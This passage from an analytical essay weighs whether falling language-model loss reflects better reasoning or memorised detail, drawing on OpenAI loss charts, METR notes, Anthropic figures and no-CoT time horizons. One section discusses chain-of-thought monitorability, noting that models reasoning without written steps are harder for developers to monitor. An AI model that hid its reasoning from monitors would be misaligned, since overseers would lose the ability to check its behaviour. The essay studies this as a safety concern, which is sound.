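The test text, company code, is also unusual. Context constrains the next token more tightly in a program than in a news story, so the code probably contains more inference tokens than ordinary text, along with names to recall or copy. Mowshowitz mentions other doubts about the chart. OpenAI has little held-out code, and it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

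Broader measures of ability didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note, less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports, on why two capability indices stayed on trend when the loss departed from its trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. The discrepancy is weak evidence against the idea that bits become more valuable as the loss falls, because reasoning training had driven much of the earlier rise in ability, and a new source of progress can replace an old one without changing the overall rate of improvement.

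Anthropic's latest figures look more favorable. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. It is unknown how much of the higher score came from the lower loss.

### Answering with no written reasoning

Scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence of how well a model can predict an inference token, because even a chat model such as GPT-4.5 can write out its working in the answer. A model predicting ordinary text can't write out its working before the next token. When it reaches "The murderer, he said, was", it must either have connected the clues while processing the earlier pages or connect them in the fixed amount of computation it performs for the next token.

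The closest available test of this is whether a model can answer a hard question correctly without first writing out its reasoning, which researchers call no-CoT ("no chain of thought") ability. It can be expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. If a model that must answer immediately solves 90 percent of the problems that take a person one minute, half of those that take four minutes and almost none that take twenty, its no-CoT time horizon is four minutes. The measure also matters for safety, because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that needs less of it is harder to monitor.

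OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, rising as the base model's loss falls. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and concluded that lower loss consistently brings better unwritten reasoning.

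This is better evidence for the value reading than GPT-4.5's test scores, because long written reasoning can't explain the improvement and the ability that improved is the one a model needs to predict inference tokens. It is also evidence against the strong form of the detail view, in which pretraining adds little besides knowledge.

Like the correlations between loss and benchmark scores, this evidence doesn't show how much of the loss is inference. Some of the improvement in reasoning may also come from memory. A model that has memorized the product of 17 and 24 can skip that step in a longer problem, and one that has seen a similar puzzle may remember the solution.

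Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover gives the example of a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once, adding computation per token without adding parameters. This example agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that reasoning depends partly on computation per token, even at equal loss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

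According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. If a model that reasons well can't predict held-out code any better after thinking about it, then inferences it could have worked out in writing make up little of its remaining loss. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but it was uncontrolled. A model may also fail to improve only because it hasn't learned to reason about the next token.

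### Scale, data and better methods

The last-bits claim began as an argument for scaling, but scale was only one reason the loss fell. GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4 and lowered the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.876, about 4 percent. The formula that Gwern extrapolated from GPT-3 implies a fall of about 10 percent for that increase in compute. The two figures come from different text, and the change of tokenizer may hide part of the improvement, but size alone clearly didn't lower OpenAI's loss much. Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI didn't always make its runs bigger in that period, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

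Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute. McCandlish said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute the models took.

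The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss probably has a similar explanation. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while also making its runs larger. gw offers this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of scale and method.

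Better methods also make it harder to tell which predictions improved when the loss falls. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Doubling that amount will probably lower the loss on held-out code, including on function names and common idioms, but may not lower the loss on novels. The model would then appear further along on OpenAI's chart without being any closer to the last bits of loss on ordinary text.

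The first step of nostalgebraist's four-step argument was that loss would keep falling without new ideas, and OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 makes that look too optimistic. nostalgebraist's own objection was that the valuable abilities might appear so close to the lowest achievable loss that only impossibly large models would reach them. New ideas weaken that objection, because better methods can lower the loss without an impossibly large model.
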